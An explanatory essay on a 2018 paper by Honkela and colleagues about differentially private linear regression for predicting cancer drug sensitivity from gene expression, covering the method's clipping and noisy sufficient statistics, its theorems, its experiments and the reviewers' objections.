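# Antti Honkela's 2018 study of differentially private drug sensitivity prediction

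## Why the study was done: predicting drug response from data that must stay private

*Efficient differentially private learning improves drug sensitivity prediction* is a machine learning paper by Antti Honkela, Mrinal Das, Arttu Nieminen, Onur Dikmen and Samuel Kaski, of the University of Helsinki and Aalto University in Finland. The journal *Biology Direct* published it on 6 February 2018. The researchers wanted to use the activity of cancer cells' genes to predict how strongly a drug acts on the cells, and to learn the prediction rule from many people's records without exposing any of those people. They used differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much one person's record can affect the output of a computation.

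Honkela and his colleagues' main claim was that their method needs only four times as many samples to match the accuracy of non-private lasso regression, under privacy guarantees they called "relatively strong". Lasso regression is a standard form of linear regression that sets most of its weights to exactly zero. The factor of four comes from comparing 800 private samples with 200 non-private ones. They wrote that earlier differentially private methods did not improve predictions at all at realistic data sizes. Their method improved them because it used few genes and clipped extreme values (moved them to the nearest end of a chosen interval) before adding noise.

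Honkela, Das and colleagues (2016) posted a preprint under the same title in June 2016, almost two years before the journal version, and revised it in July 2017. The first version had four authors and used data on 613 cell lines and 124 drugs. For the journal version, Nieminen joined them and the data grew to 985 cell lines and 265 drugs. Even 985 cell lines is a small number for this kind of learning, and the study aimed to learn from small data. In *New AI method keeps data private*, a University of Helsinki news item about a related method from the same group, Kaski acknowledged that big data makes learning easier but said that "now we can also get results from smaller data".

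### Predicting drug response from gene expression

A cancer cell line is a population of tumour cells that a laboratory keeps growing so that researchers can test many drugs on the same material. To measure a line's sensitivity to a drug, they expose it to a range of concentrations (nine in these data) and estimate the concentration that produces half the full response, called the IC50. A low IC50 means the line is sensitive, because a small amount of the drug is enough to produce that response. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the IC50.

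The prediction uses gene expression levels, which measure how active each gene is in the sample. Honkela and colleagues took both the expression and drug response measurements from the Genomics of Drug Sensitivity in Cancer project (GDSC), a public data set with expression levels for 17,490 genes. A linear model gives each gene a weight and adds up the weighted levels to predict the log IC50. With 17,490 weights to learn from fewer than a thousand cell lines, a model can easily fit chance patterns in the data, so every additional record is valuable.

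Honkela and Kaski had co-written, with many others, the 2014 report on the DREAM challenge, an open competition in drug sensitivity prediction, and the 2018 study took its accuracy measures from that work. The competition did not have to deal with privacy. The GDSC data used in 2018 did not strictly require it either, since anyone can download them, but the researchers treated most of the cell lines as confidential to represent the patient records that a hospital would hold.

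### Why removing names does not anonymise a genome

Older anonymisation schemes such as k-anonymity make identifying fields, such as age or postcode, less precise until each record matches at least k − 1 others in those fields. Someone must therefore decide which fields identify a person, but in genomic data the entire record is identifying. The schemes also fail against an attacker who has information from other sources.

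In 2013, Gymrek and colleagues profiled short repeated stretches of DNA on the Y chromosome and looked them up in genealogy databases, as *Aftermath of bustamante attack on genomic beacon service* describes. These databases pair Y chromosomes with surnames, and both pass from father to son in most societies. With the help of other public data, such as birth records, the researchers named 50 supposedly anonymous people, according to *The 10th Oxbridge varsity medical ethics debate*, a discussion of consumer genetic tests. An attacker does not need a whole genome, since as few as 30 to 80 independent single-letter variants can single out one person, according to Cho (2024) in *Privacy of single-cell gene expression data*.

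The 2018 study used gene expression data rather than DNA sequences. Expression data can reveal a person's genetic variants, because some variants raise or lower the activity of particular genes. Schadt and colleagues showed this in 2012, after researchers had long shared expression data openly on the assumption that it revealed too little about the genome to matter. The scoping review *Assessing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Genetic Data Sets* reports that Schadt's team inferred about 1,000 variants per person and matched 97.1% of expression records to the right genetic record in a simulated population of 300 million.

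Erlich and Narayanan judged in 2014 that the attack posed little practical threat, since it worked well only when the same measuring platform had produced both the reference data and the target data; *Privacy considerations for sharing genomics data* recounts the exchange. In *Assessing transcriptomic reidentification risks using discriminative sequence models* (2023), Sadhuka, Fridman and colleagues strengthened such attacks by modelling all the known variants linked to gene activity in a region together, where earlier methods could use only the independent ones. However, *A decade of research on genetic privacy*, a review of work at a Vanderbilt University centre, concludes that the risk in properly maintained databases is at present not significant, though not trivial. The better argument for a formal guarantee is probably that nobody can recall a data set after publishing it, so its owner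 has to guess what attackers will be able to do in ten years.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy avoids the guess, because it makes no assumption about what an attacker knows. It is a property of the procedure that produces a result, and the procedure must involve chance. Take two data sets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A procedure M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible result c,

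$$\frac{p(M(D)=c)}{p(M(D')=c)} \le e^{\varepsilon}.$$

ε is the privacy parameter, or privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Most experiments in the 2018 paper use ε = 2, and some use ε = 1. Changing one person's record can make any given result at most about 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1 and about 7.4 times as likely at ε = 2. Because D and D′ are interchangeable, the same factors limit how much less likely a result can become.

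These ratios limit how sure an attacker can become about a person's record. Suppose an attacker knows every record but one, and thinks two versions of that last record equally likely. After seeing the output, the attacker can be at most 73% sure of the right version if ε = 1, and at most 88% sure if ε = 2. Real attackers know much less, but a patient told that the privacy is "relatively strong" might still expect a limit lower than 88%. The choice of an acceptable ε is a matter of policy rather than mathematics. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), an updated version of the 2006 paper that introduced the definition, calls ε a parameter "chosen by policy". NIST, the US standards institute, describes differential privacy as a relatively mature technology, used by large technology companies and the US Census Bureau, that still lacks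 standards.

Differential privacy limits what a study reveals through any one person's record, but the study can still reveal facts about the population, which matters in medicine. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Alice, whom an attacker knows to be a smoker. If a differentially private study shows that smoking is associated with lung disease, the attacker will conclude that Alice is at high risk, but would have concluded the same had she stayed out of the study.

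"Differ in one record" has two conventional meanings. Honkela and colleagues compare data sets of equal size in which one record has different content, while the other convention adds or removes a record. They chose theirs because it makes clear that the number of samples is not secret, which simplifies tuning. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a procedure with ε = 1 under the add-or-remove convention is guaranteed to satisfy only ε = 2 under the replacement convention. The ε values in this study therefore can't be compared directly with those from studies that use the other convention.

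### Noise, sensitivity and the budget

The usual way to achieve the guarantee is to compute a statistic exactly and add random noise before releasing it. How much noise depends on the statistic's sensitivity: the most that it can change when somebody replaces one record. (The word has nothing to do with drug sensitivity, an unlucky overlap in this subject.) The Laplace mechanism draws the noise from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric distribution with a sharp peak at zero, and sets its scale to

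$$\text{noise scale} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\varepsilon}.$$

This works because shifting a Laplace distribution changes its density at any point by a factor of at most e to the power (distance / scale). One record can shift the true answer by at most the sensitivity, so it can change the density by a factor of at most e to the power ε, where ε is the sensitivity divided by the scale.

Suppose a hospital wants to publish the average of one measurement over 500 patients, and every value lies between 0 and 1. Replacing one patient moves the average by at most 1/500, so the sensitivity is 0.002. At ε = 1, the scale of the noise added for privacy is also 0.002, and the published average will typically be off by about 0.003, which few people would notice. If a few extreme patients mean that values can run from 0 to 100, the noise is a hundred times larger, even if nearly everyone still falls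 between 0 and 1. Clipping the values to a narrower range reduces this noise.

When several private releases come from the same data, their total ε is the sum of their separate ones. If the hospital publishes ten such averages and wants to stay within ε = 1 overall, it can use 0.1 for each, which raises the noise scale on each average from 0.002 to 0.02. That is still tolerable. For all 17,490 genes in the GDSC data, the scale would be about 35, on averages that lie between 0 and 1, and the release would be useless. This is why the 2018 method uses a small number of genes. The total ε also need not be divided equally, and Honkela and his colleagues gave a larger share to the sums that mattered most for prediction.

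Once a noisy statistic is released, anyone can compute with it without further loss of privacy. A hospital could therefore add noise once to a few sums over its records and let others use the noisy sums to fit a regression. Honkela and colleagues based their method on this approach.

### The warfarin warning

Errors matter more in a prescription than in an average. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) examined how private models might affect patients and found that they could cause harm. They studied warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too little can lead to a stroke, too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding, and the right dose can differ tenfold between people, partly because of two genes. Researchers had therefore built linear models that predict a patient's dose from genotype, age, height and similar facts.

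Fredrikson and colleagues first showed that such a model leaks private information. An attacker who had the model, a patient's stable dose and some background facts could guess the patient's variant of one of the genes with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 36% without the model. The researchers called this attack model inversion. Part of the leak, as in Alice's case, comes from facts about the population. But the guesses were also about 4% more accurate for patients whose records were used to train the model, and differential privacy should remove this extra accuracy.

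They then trained private models on 2,644 patients with two existing methods, at privacy budgets from ε = 0.25 to ε = 100. One method adds noise to the function that the regression minimises, and the other produces a noisy synthetic data set and fits an ordinary regression to it. To see how the models would perform in a clinic, they simulated a trial on patients drawn from another 853. Each simulated patient took warfarin for 90 days under three regimes, which started with the standard fixed dose of 10 mg, a dose from the ordinary genetic model, and a dose from a private model. They used a physiological model to simulate the clotting response and published risk figures to convert it into probabilities of stroke, bleeding and death.

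The private regression hid the genotype when ε was 1 or less. But at budgets up to ε = 5, patients dosed by the private models did worse than patients given the fixed dose, with a risk of death or other serious events up to 1.26 times as high. The private models began to help only from ε = 20, where they gave little privacy. The size of the effect is striking because the model influenced doses only in the first week. From day 8, all the patients followed the same protocol. The team concluded that no budget made the methods available at the time both private and safe, and called for better ones.

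The 2018 experiments used ε = 1 and ε = 2, which fall within the range where the warfarin models did harm. Honkela and colleagues responded to this warning by agreeing that the more accurate non-private methods are "certainly preferable" where enough unrestricted data exist. But they thought this situation unusual. More often, a clinic has a small public data set or a handful of local patients willing to share their records, while privacy rules restrict access to far larger collections at other hospitals. The clinic can then learn from the small open set alone or combine it with a large private one. To compare these options, the group trained a baseline model on ten non-private cell lines and private models on the same ten plus 100 to 800 lines protected by differential privacy. Ji and colleagues had combined public and private data in 2014 for a different kind of regression, but the Finnish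 group considered the results quite inaccurate.

Their second answer was that the extra error due to privacy shrinks as data accumulate, much as the noise on the average in the hospital example shrinks in proportion to the number of patients. Doubling the number of samples lets one halve ε at the same accuracy. They also hoped that methods able to use protected data would give data owners a reason to share it, which they thought had been missing.

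This reply is reasonable, but it answers a somewhat different question. The warfarin patients' alternative was a fixed dose with regular blood tests, not a model trained on ten people, and the private models did worse than that fixed dose and testing. A private model can easily beat a model trained on very little data and still be worse than ordinary care. The 2018 study does not show whether this would be true in cancer treatment, because it scored how well a model ranks cell lines and did not simulate patient outcomes.

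## How the method works and what its proofs guarantee

Honkela and colleagues named their method robust private linear regression. The noisy sums that a hospital releases under it come in three sets.

### From records to noisy sums

The researchers first cut the 17,490 genes down to 64 that are often mutated in cancer, ranked these by how many mutations a public database lists for each, and used the top ten in most experiments. They chose the genes using prior knowledge rather than the private records, so this step used none of the privacy budget. They then subtracted each gene's mean and scaled each cell line's expression values to unit length (their squares add up to 1), which gives every line the same weight. They also subtracted the mean from the responses to each drug.

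Next comes clipping. For an input x and a response y,

$$x \to \max(-B_x, \min(B_x, x)), \qquad y \to \max(-B_y, \min(B_y, y)).$$

Researchers at the time usually shrank all the data linearly to fit the bounds, so a few outliers could compress everyone else's values into a narrow range.

The hospital then computes three sets of sums over its n clipped records:

$$xx = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^T, \qquad xy = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i y_i, \qquad yy = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i^2.$$

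Here $x_i$ is the list of d gene values for record i. The xx sums form a d × d table that records how much each gene varies and how the genes vary together. The xy sums, one per gene, record how each gene varies with the response, and yy records the spread of the responses. Together these sums are the sufficient statistics, which are all that is needed from the data to fit a linear regression, apart from n, which is public here. With ten genes there are 66 distinct numbers, however many patients the hospital has.

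The method divides the privacy budget ε into shares p₁, p₂ and p₃ that add up to 1. It adds Laplace noise to each set of sums, with a scale equal to the set's sensitivity divided by its part of the budget. Nieminen (2017) derives the sensitivities step by step in *Differentially Private Robust Linear Regression*, a master's thesis written during the project. Replacing one record swaps one product of two inputs for another in each entry of xx. Both products lie between $-B_x^2$ and $B_x^2$, so each entry changes by at most $2B_x^2$. The table is symmetric and has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, so their total change is at most $(d^2+d)B_x^2$. Each of the d entries of xy changes by at most $2B_xB_y$. The single number yy changes by at most $B_y^2$, because the square being replaced and its replacement both lie between 0 and $B_y^2$.

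| Sums | Distinct numbers | Sensitivity | Noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| xx | d(d + 1)/2 | $(d^2+d)B_x^2$ | $(d^2+d)B_x^2/(p_1\varepsilon)$ |
| xy | d | $2dB_xB_y$ | $2dB_xB_y/(p_2\varepsilon)$ |
| yy | 1 | $B_y^2$ | $B_y^2/(p_3\varepsilon)$ |

The sensitivity figure for xx is a little too high. The table's diagonal entries are sums of squares, so each can change by at most $B_x^2$, and $d^2B_x^2$ would be enough. With ten genes, the higher figure makes the noise 10% larger than necessary. As Nieminen notes, overestimating a sensitivity never weakens privacy, but it reduces accuracy.

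The final version gives 35% of the budget to xx, 60% to xy and 5% to yy. The group found these shares through trials on synthetic data. Nieminen thinks it makes sense that xy needs the most, because only those sums connect the genes to the response.

### Fitting the model

The holder of any non-private records clips them at the same bounds, computes the same sums without noise and adds them to the noisy sums. Adding the sums from separate data sets gives the same result as pooling the records first, so several hospitals could each release their own noisy sums, although the noise would also add up.

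The combined sums go into a Bayesian linear regression. This model starts from the assumption that each gene's weight is probably near zero and lets the data pull it away. If the strength of that assumption (λ₀) and the precision of the responses (λ) are known, the best estimate of the weights is

$$\mu = (\lambda_0 I + \lambda\, xx)^{-1}\,\lambda\, xy,$$

where I is the identity matrix. The 2016 version of the method used this formula with fixed values of λ and λ₀. It needed only xx and xy, and it split the budget evenly between them.

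Nieminen replaced the fixed values with probability distributions, so nobody has to guess them. The calculation then also uses yy, and the weights no longer have an exact formula. The program fits an approximate distribution to the weights, draws 5,000 sets from it and averages the predictions. It treats the noisy sums as exact and gives private and non-private records equal weight.

### What clipping does to the noise

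Suppose a hospital has 800 private records with ten genes each and a total privacy budget of ε = 2. The xx sums get 35% of the budget, or 0.7. Each row has unit length, so its ten squared inputs add up to 1 and a typical input has a magnitude of about 0.32. Each diagonal entry of xx is the sum of one gene's squared inputs over all 800 records, and these entries average 80.

No input in such a row can exceed 1, so setting $B_x$ = 1 clips nothing. The noise added to the entries then has a scale of 110/0.7, or about 157, while the entries average 80. Roughly three in ten of these noisy sums of squares would be negative, which is impossible for a real sum of squares.

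Lowering $B_x$ to 0.158, half a standard deviation, cuts the noise scale by a factor of 40, to about 3.9. The sums shrink by a factor of only four or somewhat more. No squared input can now exceed 0.025, so a diagonal entry can be at most 20. The noise was twice the size of a typical entry and is now about a fifth of the largest possible one. Shrinking all the inputs linearly would not have helped, because the sums and the noise would have shrunk equally.

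This comparison flatters clipping somewhat, because the noise formula makes no use of the unit length of the rows. If some inputs in such a row are large, the others must be small. For a row v of unit length, the absolute products in the distinct entries of xx add up to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(\textstyle\sum_i |v_i|\big)^2 + \sum_i v_i^2\Big] \le \frac{d+1}{2}.$$

Replacing one row by another therefore changes xx by at most d + 1 in total, which is 11 here rather than 110. A noise scale of 11/0.7, or about 16, would have been enough without clipping the inputs. That is again about a fifth of the average entry of 80. For the xx sums in this example, a tighter formula would have reduced the noise as much as clipping did. The method still needs a bound on the responses, because the logarithm of an IC50 has no natural limit.

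The same example helps explain the budget shares. The noise on yy has a scale of $10B_y^2$, but yy is a sum of 800 squares and will usually be several hundred times $B_y^2$, so 5% of the budget is enough. Each entry of xy is a sum of products with different signs. If a gene is only weakly related to the response, most of these products cancel, and even moderate noise can hide what remains.

### How fast the private model approaches the non-private one

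Honkela and colleagues stated eight theorems. Theorem 6 is the privacy guarantee, and its proof uses only the sensitivities above and the rule that privacy budgets add up. The other seven concern accuracy, meaning how close a private estimate comes to the non-private estimate from the same data as n grows.

Theorem 1 shows that the distance between the private and non-private estimates cannot shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of records. Replacing one record moves a non-private average by an amount proportional to 1/n. If the private estimate nearly always fell much closer than that to the non-private one, its results before and after the replacement would fall in separate regions. Anyone who saw the result could then tell which record was in the data, so the privacy guarantee would not hold for any finite ε. The proof covers averages and similar quantities. The researchers conjectured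 the same limit for Bayesian estimates in general, including regression weights.

Their method reaches this rate, which they called asymptotically efficient. For the mean of a normal distribution (Theorems 3 and 5), the hospital adds noise of a fixed size to the sum and then effectively divides by n, so the error shrinks as 1/n. For regression (Theorems 7 and 8), the xx and xy sums grow in proportion to n while the noise added to them stays the same size, so their relative error shrinks as 1/n, and so does the error in the weights. Theorem 2 extends the convergence to any measure of a model's usefulness that depends continuously on the weights. Rank correlation does not quite meet this condition, because it jumps whenever two predictions swap places.

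The regression proofs cover the simpler 2016 design, with λ and λ₀ fixed and the privacy budget split evenly between xx and xy. The published results came from a version that uses three sets of sums and an approximate fit. The proofs do not cover that version, though it is unlikely to behave very differently.

The proofs also yield a bound on the error in the weights, which holds with high probability:

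$$O\!\left(\frac{d^2 B_x B_y\,\lVert S^{-1}\rVert + d^3 B_x^2\,\lVert S^{-1}\rVert^2\,\lVert s\rVert}{n\,\varepsilon}\right).$$

S and s are the xx and xy sums divided by n, and the double bars measure their size. The d² term comes from the noise on xy, and the d³ term comes from the noise on xx. Going from 10 genes to 64 multiplies d² by 41 and d³ by 262, while the error bound shrinks only in proportion to n. A hospital might therefore need hundreds of times as many patients to use all 64 genes with the same error. The real increase may be smaller, because this is an upper bound and S and s also change with the number of genes. Still, it is a strong argument for using few genes, even when the extra ones carry useful information.

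### Noise on records and noise on sums

Theorem 4 concerns the alternative of adding noise separately to every record before any analysis, which Honkela and colleagues called naive input perturbation. They stated that an estimate of a normal mean made this way never converges to the non-private one, but their proof is wrong. It uses the central limit theorem to argue that the average of n independent noise terms keeps a fixed spread. That theorem describes the sum of the terms divided by √n, whereas an average is the sum divided by n, so its spread shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The estimate therefore does converge, but more slowly than the group's own method, whose noise shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With 800 records, naive input perturbation adds about 28 times as much noise to the estimate as the group's method.

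In regression, however, the conclusion of Theorem 4 is right unless the analyst corrects for the noise. Squaring a noisy input also squares the noise, which can then no longer cancel out. Every record adds the same expected amount to the diagonal of xx, so the excess grows as fast as the real sum. The inputs then seem to vary a lot without affecting the response, which pulls the weights towards zero however many records there are. An analyst who knows the size of the noise can subtract the expected excess, but the slower rate remains.

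*Benchmarking the Utility of Privacy-Preserving Cox Regression Under Data-Driven Clipping Bounds* (Fukuyama, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports this shrinkage in medical data. Cox regression estimates how patients' characteristics affect their risk of an event, such as death, over time. The team ran it on five clinical data sets of 168 to 6,524 patients, 1,000 times for each setting. When they added noise to every patient's characteristics at ε = 1, the estimated effects shrank towards zero, and about 90% of the significant ones lost statistical significance, even in the largest data set. When they added noise to the fitted coefficients instead, the models with ε of 5 or more ranked patients almost as well as models without noise.

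In the 2018 method, the hospital computes sums from its data and adds noise to them once, before anyone fits a model. "Sufficient statistics perturbation" is a clear name for this because it identifies where the noise goes. Nieminen classes the method as output perturbation, since the sums have already been computed, and uses "input perturbation" only for noise on the data themselves. But a rival method in the experiments is also called output perturbation, and it adds noise to the fitted weights. The phrase "naive input perturbation" can also cause confusion, because it might suggest that the 2018 method is a cleverer kind of input perturbation.

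### The error that more data do not remove

All these convergence results compare a private model with a non-private model fitted to data within the same fixed bounds. They show that the effect of the noise disappears as the data grow, but not that the effect of clipping does. A bound of half a standard deviation clips about 62% of normally distributed values. If the hospital keeps that bound as it collects more data, the private weights converge to those of a regression on the clipped data, which can differ from those of a regression on the original data.

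Honkela and colleagues wrote that more samples can always bring the method arbitrarily close to "the corresponding non-private model". This is true if that model also uses clipped data. To approach an ordinary regression, the hospital would have to widen the clipping bounds as the number of samples, n, grows. For normally distributed data, the bounds could grow very slowly, roughly as the square root of log n, and the error from the noise would still shrink almost as fast as 1/n. None of the group's theorems covers bounds that change with n, although in practice they chose new bounds for each sample size, and in their simulations the benefit of clipping faded in very large samples.

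### Bounds taken from the private data

A privacy budget of ε = 2 covers a model of only one drug. If a hospital released separate models for all 265 drugs in the study, each at ε = 2, the total would be 530. Honkela and colleagues pointed out that models for q drugs can share the same xx sums, which reduces the total to (q + 1)ε/2, but for 265 drugs that is still 266. They suggested modelling fewer drugs or collecting more samples.

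A more serious problem is that the bounds depend on the private data. In the privacy proof, Nieminen assumes that two data sets differing in one record are clipped at the same bounds. But in the experiments, the group set each bound to a chosen multiple of a standard deviation computed from the private data, without adding noise or using any of the privacy budget. Replacing one record changes the standard deviation, which changes the bound and every value clipped to it.

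This hardly matters for the inputs, because when rows have unit length and ten centred values, the standard deviation is close to 0.32 almost regardless of what the records contain. The group could simply have used that number.

It can matter a lot for the responses. Suppose $B_y$ is half a standard deviation and one of 800 normally distributed responses changes from average to five standard deviations above average. The standard deviation rises by only 1.6%, but this moves the roughly 490 responses at the bounds outwards. The yy sum rises by about 16 times the $B_y^2$ that the proof allows for. Some results then become about five times as likely, whereas yy's share of the privacy budget permits a factor of only 1.1. Responses have no upper limit, so a sufficiently extreme one would violate the privacy guarantee for any finite ε.

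The bounds can also leak information about the private responses directly. Whoever holds the non-private records needs the bounds to clip them, and anyone who has the bounds and knows what multiple of the standard deviation they were set at can calculate the exact standard deviation of the private responses. An attacker who also knew every private response but one could narrow the last one down to two values.

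The group also subtracted means computed from the data without including this step in the privacy accounting, so one person's record slightly affected everyone else's values before clipping. Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, write that privacy accounting often overlooks such steps. A crude analysis treats every record as changed and multiplies ε by the number of records, which would raise it from 2 to 1,600. Hu and colleagues derived much tighter bounds for several common steps, including scaling, so the actual added privacy loss may be modest. But their results assume that the data lie within known limits from the start, and the raw responses do not.

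Nieminen's thesis never discusses the privacy loss from computing the means or the bounds from private data. In the general introduction to differential privacy, however, Nieminen warns that releasing exact statistics can undermine private statistics released from the same data. Fukuyama and colleagues stated that the formal guarantee does not hold in their own study because they clipped at the smallest and largest values they observed, and that their results are optimistic.

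Honkela and his colleagues name two ways to set the bounds privately. One is to choose them without looking at the data, for example from medical knowledge, and the other is to use part of the privacy budget to estimate them. Their 2017 version for data held by many parties does the latter, using part of the budget to estimate the standard deviations. A hospital with a few non-private records could also estimate the bounds from those. The 2018 experiments did none of this, so the reported values of ε = 1 and ε = 2 cover only the noise added to the sums, not the whole procedure. This harmed nobody's privacy because the cell lines were public, but a version that used part of its budget to estimate the bounds would probably be somewhat less accurate.

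## What the experiments found and what the reviewers disputed

Before running their method on real data, Honkela and colleagues used simulated records to choose how to split the privacy budget and how tightly to clip, because comparing many settings on the private records would itself have leaked information. For each simulated data set, they drew ten random weights. Each record had ten independent, normally distributed inputs, and its response was the weighted sum of those inputs plus random noise.

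To choose the split, Honkela and his colleagues simulated data sets of 500 records, about half the size of the GDSC data, and tried all 171 ways of dividing ε = 2 in steps of 5%. For each division, they searched for the best clipping bounds and averaged the accuracy over five data sets and five draws of the noise. The final version uses the most accurate split. Its predictions had a Spearman's rank correlation of about 0.7 with the true responses, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. This split gave yy 5%, the smallest share tested, so an even smaller share might have been enough.

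After settling the split, the researchers tried 400 pairs of bounds, one for the inputs and one for the responses, each between 0.1 and 2 standard deviations. The best bound could be below half a standard deviation, which means clipping most of the values. Tighter bounds made private regression much more accurate, with only a small loss of accuracy in non-private regression. The researchers saw a similar effect with more inputs and with data from a distribution so prone to extreme values that it has no mean.

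### Why a ranking survives heavy clipping

It may seem odd that a model can learn much from data in which most values sit at one of two limits. But the group scored only the order of the predictions, and the order does not depend on the overall size of the weights. Suppose that the inputs are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and write c(x) for the clipped version of an input x. A regression on the clipped inputs then turns each true weight $\beta_j$ into

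$$\beta_j' = \beta_j\,\frac{E[x\,c(x)]}{E[c(x)^2]}.$$

The fraction is the same for every input. At a bound of half a standard deviation it is about 2.07, so all ten weights roughly double. Predictions for new, unclipped records also roughly double, and their order does not change. Clipping the responses as well changes the weights by nearly a common factor, provided no single input dominates.

Gene expression does not fit these assumptions, because the activity of many genes rises and falls together. Clipping can then change some weights more than others and so reorder the predictions. The argument is therefore only suggestive for real data, but the GDSC results are consistent with it, since accuracy fell only slightly when the group clipped the data without adding noise.

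### The test on cancer cell lines

For each of the 265 drugs, the group randomly split the 985 cell lines 50 times. Each time, they kept 100 lines for testing and treated 30 as non-private and the rest as private. The main comparison used ten of the non-private lines and between 100 and 800 private ones. They then dropped lines that had no measurement for the drug, so 800 is an upper limit for some drugs.

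Honkela and his colleagues scored the predictions with two measures from the DREAM challenge, Spearman's correlation and the weighted probabilistic concordance index (wpc-index). The wpc-index depends on how many pairs of cell lines a model puts in the right order. It allows for measurement error and gives some drugs more weight than others.

The two rival private methods were output perturbation, in a 2015 version by Wu and colleagues, and the functional mechanism, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2012. The functional mechanism takes an approach that had already done badly in the warfarin study. The table shows where each method adds noise and how well it performed, measured by Spearman's correlation at ε = 2 with ten genes unless otherwise noted.

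| Method | Where the noise goes | Outcome as the data grow to 800 private lines |
|---|---|---|
| Robust private linear regression | Sums over clipped data | Rises well above the baseline, close to non-private regression |
| The same without clipping | Sums over unclipped data | Stays near zero |
| Functional mechanism | Function to be minimised | Stays near zero |
| Output perturbation | Fitted weights | Rises slowly, never reaches the baseline |
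| Linear regression | None | Rises quickly |
| Linear regression with clipping | None | Slightly below ordinary regression |
| Lasso (number of genes uncertain) | None | Clearly the best |

The baseline was a regression on the ten non-private cell lines alone. At ε = 1 all the private methods did worse, but their ranking stayed the same.

All of these correlations are low. Nieminen plots them on a scale that ends at 0.25. For normally distributed values, a model with a correlation of 0.2 puts two randomly chosen cell lines in the right order about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A method that performs "close to non-private regression" is therefore still a weak predictor.

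The method also needs a certain amount of private data before it helps. When the first 100 private cell lines were added to the ten non-private ones, accuracy fell, and it fell further at ε = 1 than at ε = 2. Nieminen saw the same drop in simulated data and explains that the harm from the noise outweighed the benefit of the extra records. Accuracy recovered quickly as more private lines were added.

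Clipping was what made the method work. Without it, the group's own method did as badly as the functional mechanism, and there is a reason for the resemblance. Linear regression minimises the sum of squared errors, which for weights β is

$$\sum_i (y_i - x_i^T\beta)^2 = yy - 2\beta^T xy + \beta^T xx\,\beta.$$

The functional mechanism adds noise to the coefficients of this expression, which are the same three sums. Honkela and colleagues wrote that the rival methods could not directly benefit from clipping because their formulations were different, but this seems wrong for the functional mechanism. The group could have clipped the data and rescaled them to fill the range the mechanism expects, which would have strengthened the signal under the same noise, but they did not try this. Their results are strong evidence for clipping, but weaker evidence about whether the rival methods are worse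 when every method uses it.

The group also varied the number of genes from 5 to 40, the number of non-private lines from 0 to 30, and ε from 1 to 3. More genes improved non-private regression, but the private method then needed more data to do equally well. Extra non-private lines made a noticeable difference only when there were very few private ones. Nieminen reports these results relative to a baseline regression on ten non-private lines with 40 genes. The scale ends at 1.7, which apparently means 1.7 times the baseline's correlation.

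The results rose and fell unevenly when the model used many genes. Nieminen suspects that this was partly due to the order in which the genes entered the model, since the number of known mutations in a gene is an imperfect guide to its importance. The clipping bounds and the budget split may also have suited ten genes better than forty.

### Where the factor of four comes from

The July 2017 preprint does not include the claim that the method matches lasso with only four times as many samples. In that version, Honkela and colleagues reported only Spearman's correlation and did not test lasso. They added lasso in reply to a reviewer, because it had been the best method in the DREAM challenge among those that used only expression data. They also added the wpc-index in the journal version.

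Lasso clearly outperformed every other method on Spearman's correlation, but on the wpc-index it did about as well as ordinary regression, with the private method quite close behind. Right after reporting these results, the group made the claim about 800 and 200 samples without naming a measure. The claim must rest mainly on the wpc-index, given lasso's lead on Spearman's correlation.

The group called the wpc-index the more relevant of the two measures, and it comes from the DREAM challenge, so they did not invent it to suit their results. But the abstract mentions only "predictive accuracy", so its readers cannot know that the other measure was less favourable. *Privacy-preserving and secure AI* (2020), a Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence poster about a research programme that Honkela coordinated, repeats the factor of four without naming a measure.

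The finding that a private model needs four times as much data as a non-private one comes from a single point, with ε = 2 and a separate privacy budget for each drug. The noise added to the sums has a fixed size, so it affects small data sets more. A private model would probably need more than 200 cell lines to match a non-private model trained on 50.

How impressive the claim is depends on how many genes lasso could use, which the paper does not make clear. According to the caption of the main results figure, every method used ten genes except one baseline, which used 64. Lasso should therefore also have had ten. Lasso is good at picking a few useful inputs from a great many, so with ten preselected genes it would hardly count as "state-of-the-art".

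The caption may be wrong, though. With ten inputs and hundreds of records, lasso and ordinary regression usually make almost the same predictions, yet lasso was clearly ahead on one measure. The group also took lasso's success as a sign that better gene selection could improve private regression, which makes little sense if lasso chose from the same ten genes. If lasso had thousands of genes to choose from, matching its results with ten genes and a privacy guarantee was a considerable achievement.

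### What the reviewers objected to

*Biology Direct* published the paper with the reviewers' names, their reports and the group's replies. The first reviewer, Zoltan Gaspari of Pázmány Péter Catholic University in Hungary, saw "little biological significance" in the work. He thought the drug data were merely a technical choice and the correlations on real data seemed irrelevant even in the best cases. He also asked why clipping values and discarding genes would not lose biological information, and he wanted an example with real data that clearly showed both the biology and the privacy.

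The group replied that predicting drug sensitivity was their main reason for developing the method, and that it mattered as a proof of principle for sharing genomic data. They defended clipping and discarding genes by saying that all models simplify, and that theirs was still easy to interpret because it combined a simple transformation of each variable with a linear regression. They added that they had used the largest collection of real data available, and that collecting more would be very expensive.

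This defends the study's purpose better than its biology. The group added the comparison with lasso but did not explain why such low correlations should matter to a biologist or examine which genes the predictions depended on. Gaspari's doubt about the discarded genes was also reasonable, because the activity of a gene that often mutates in cancer does not necessarily predict the response to a drug. In *Representation Transfer for Differentially Private Drug Sensitivity Prediction* (2019), Niinimäki, Heikkilä and colleagues got better accuracy from inputs learned from public data.

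David Kreil of the University of Warwick was much more favourable. He mentioned the public objections to an agreement that gave DeepMind access to British hospital data, and thought the work might have substantial impact beyond its own field. He praised how carefully the group had chosen their settings. He noted that simulated data may not resemble real data, but that tuning the settings on poorly matched data would, if anything, make the method look worse than it is.

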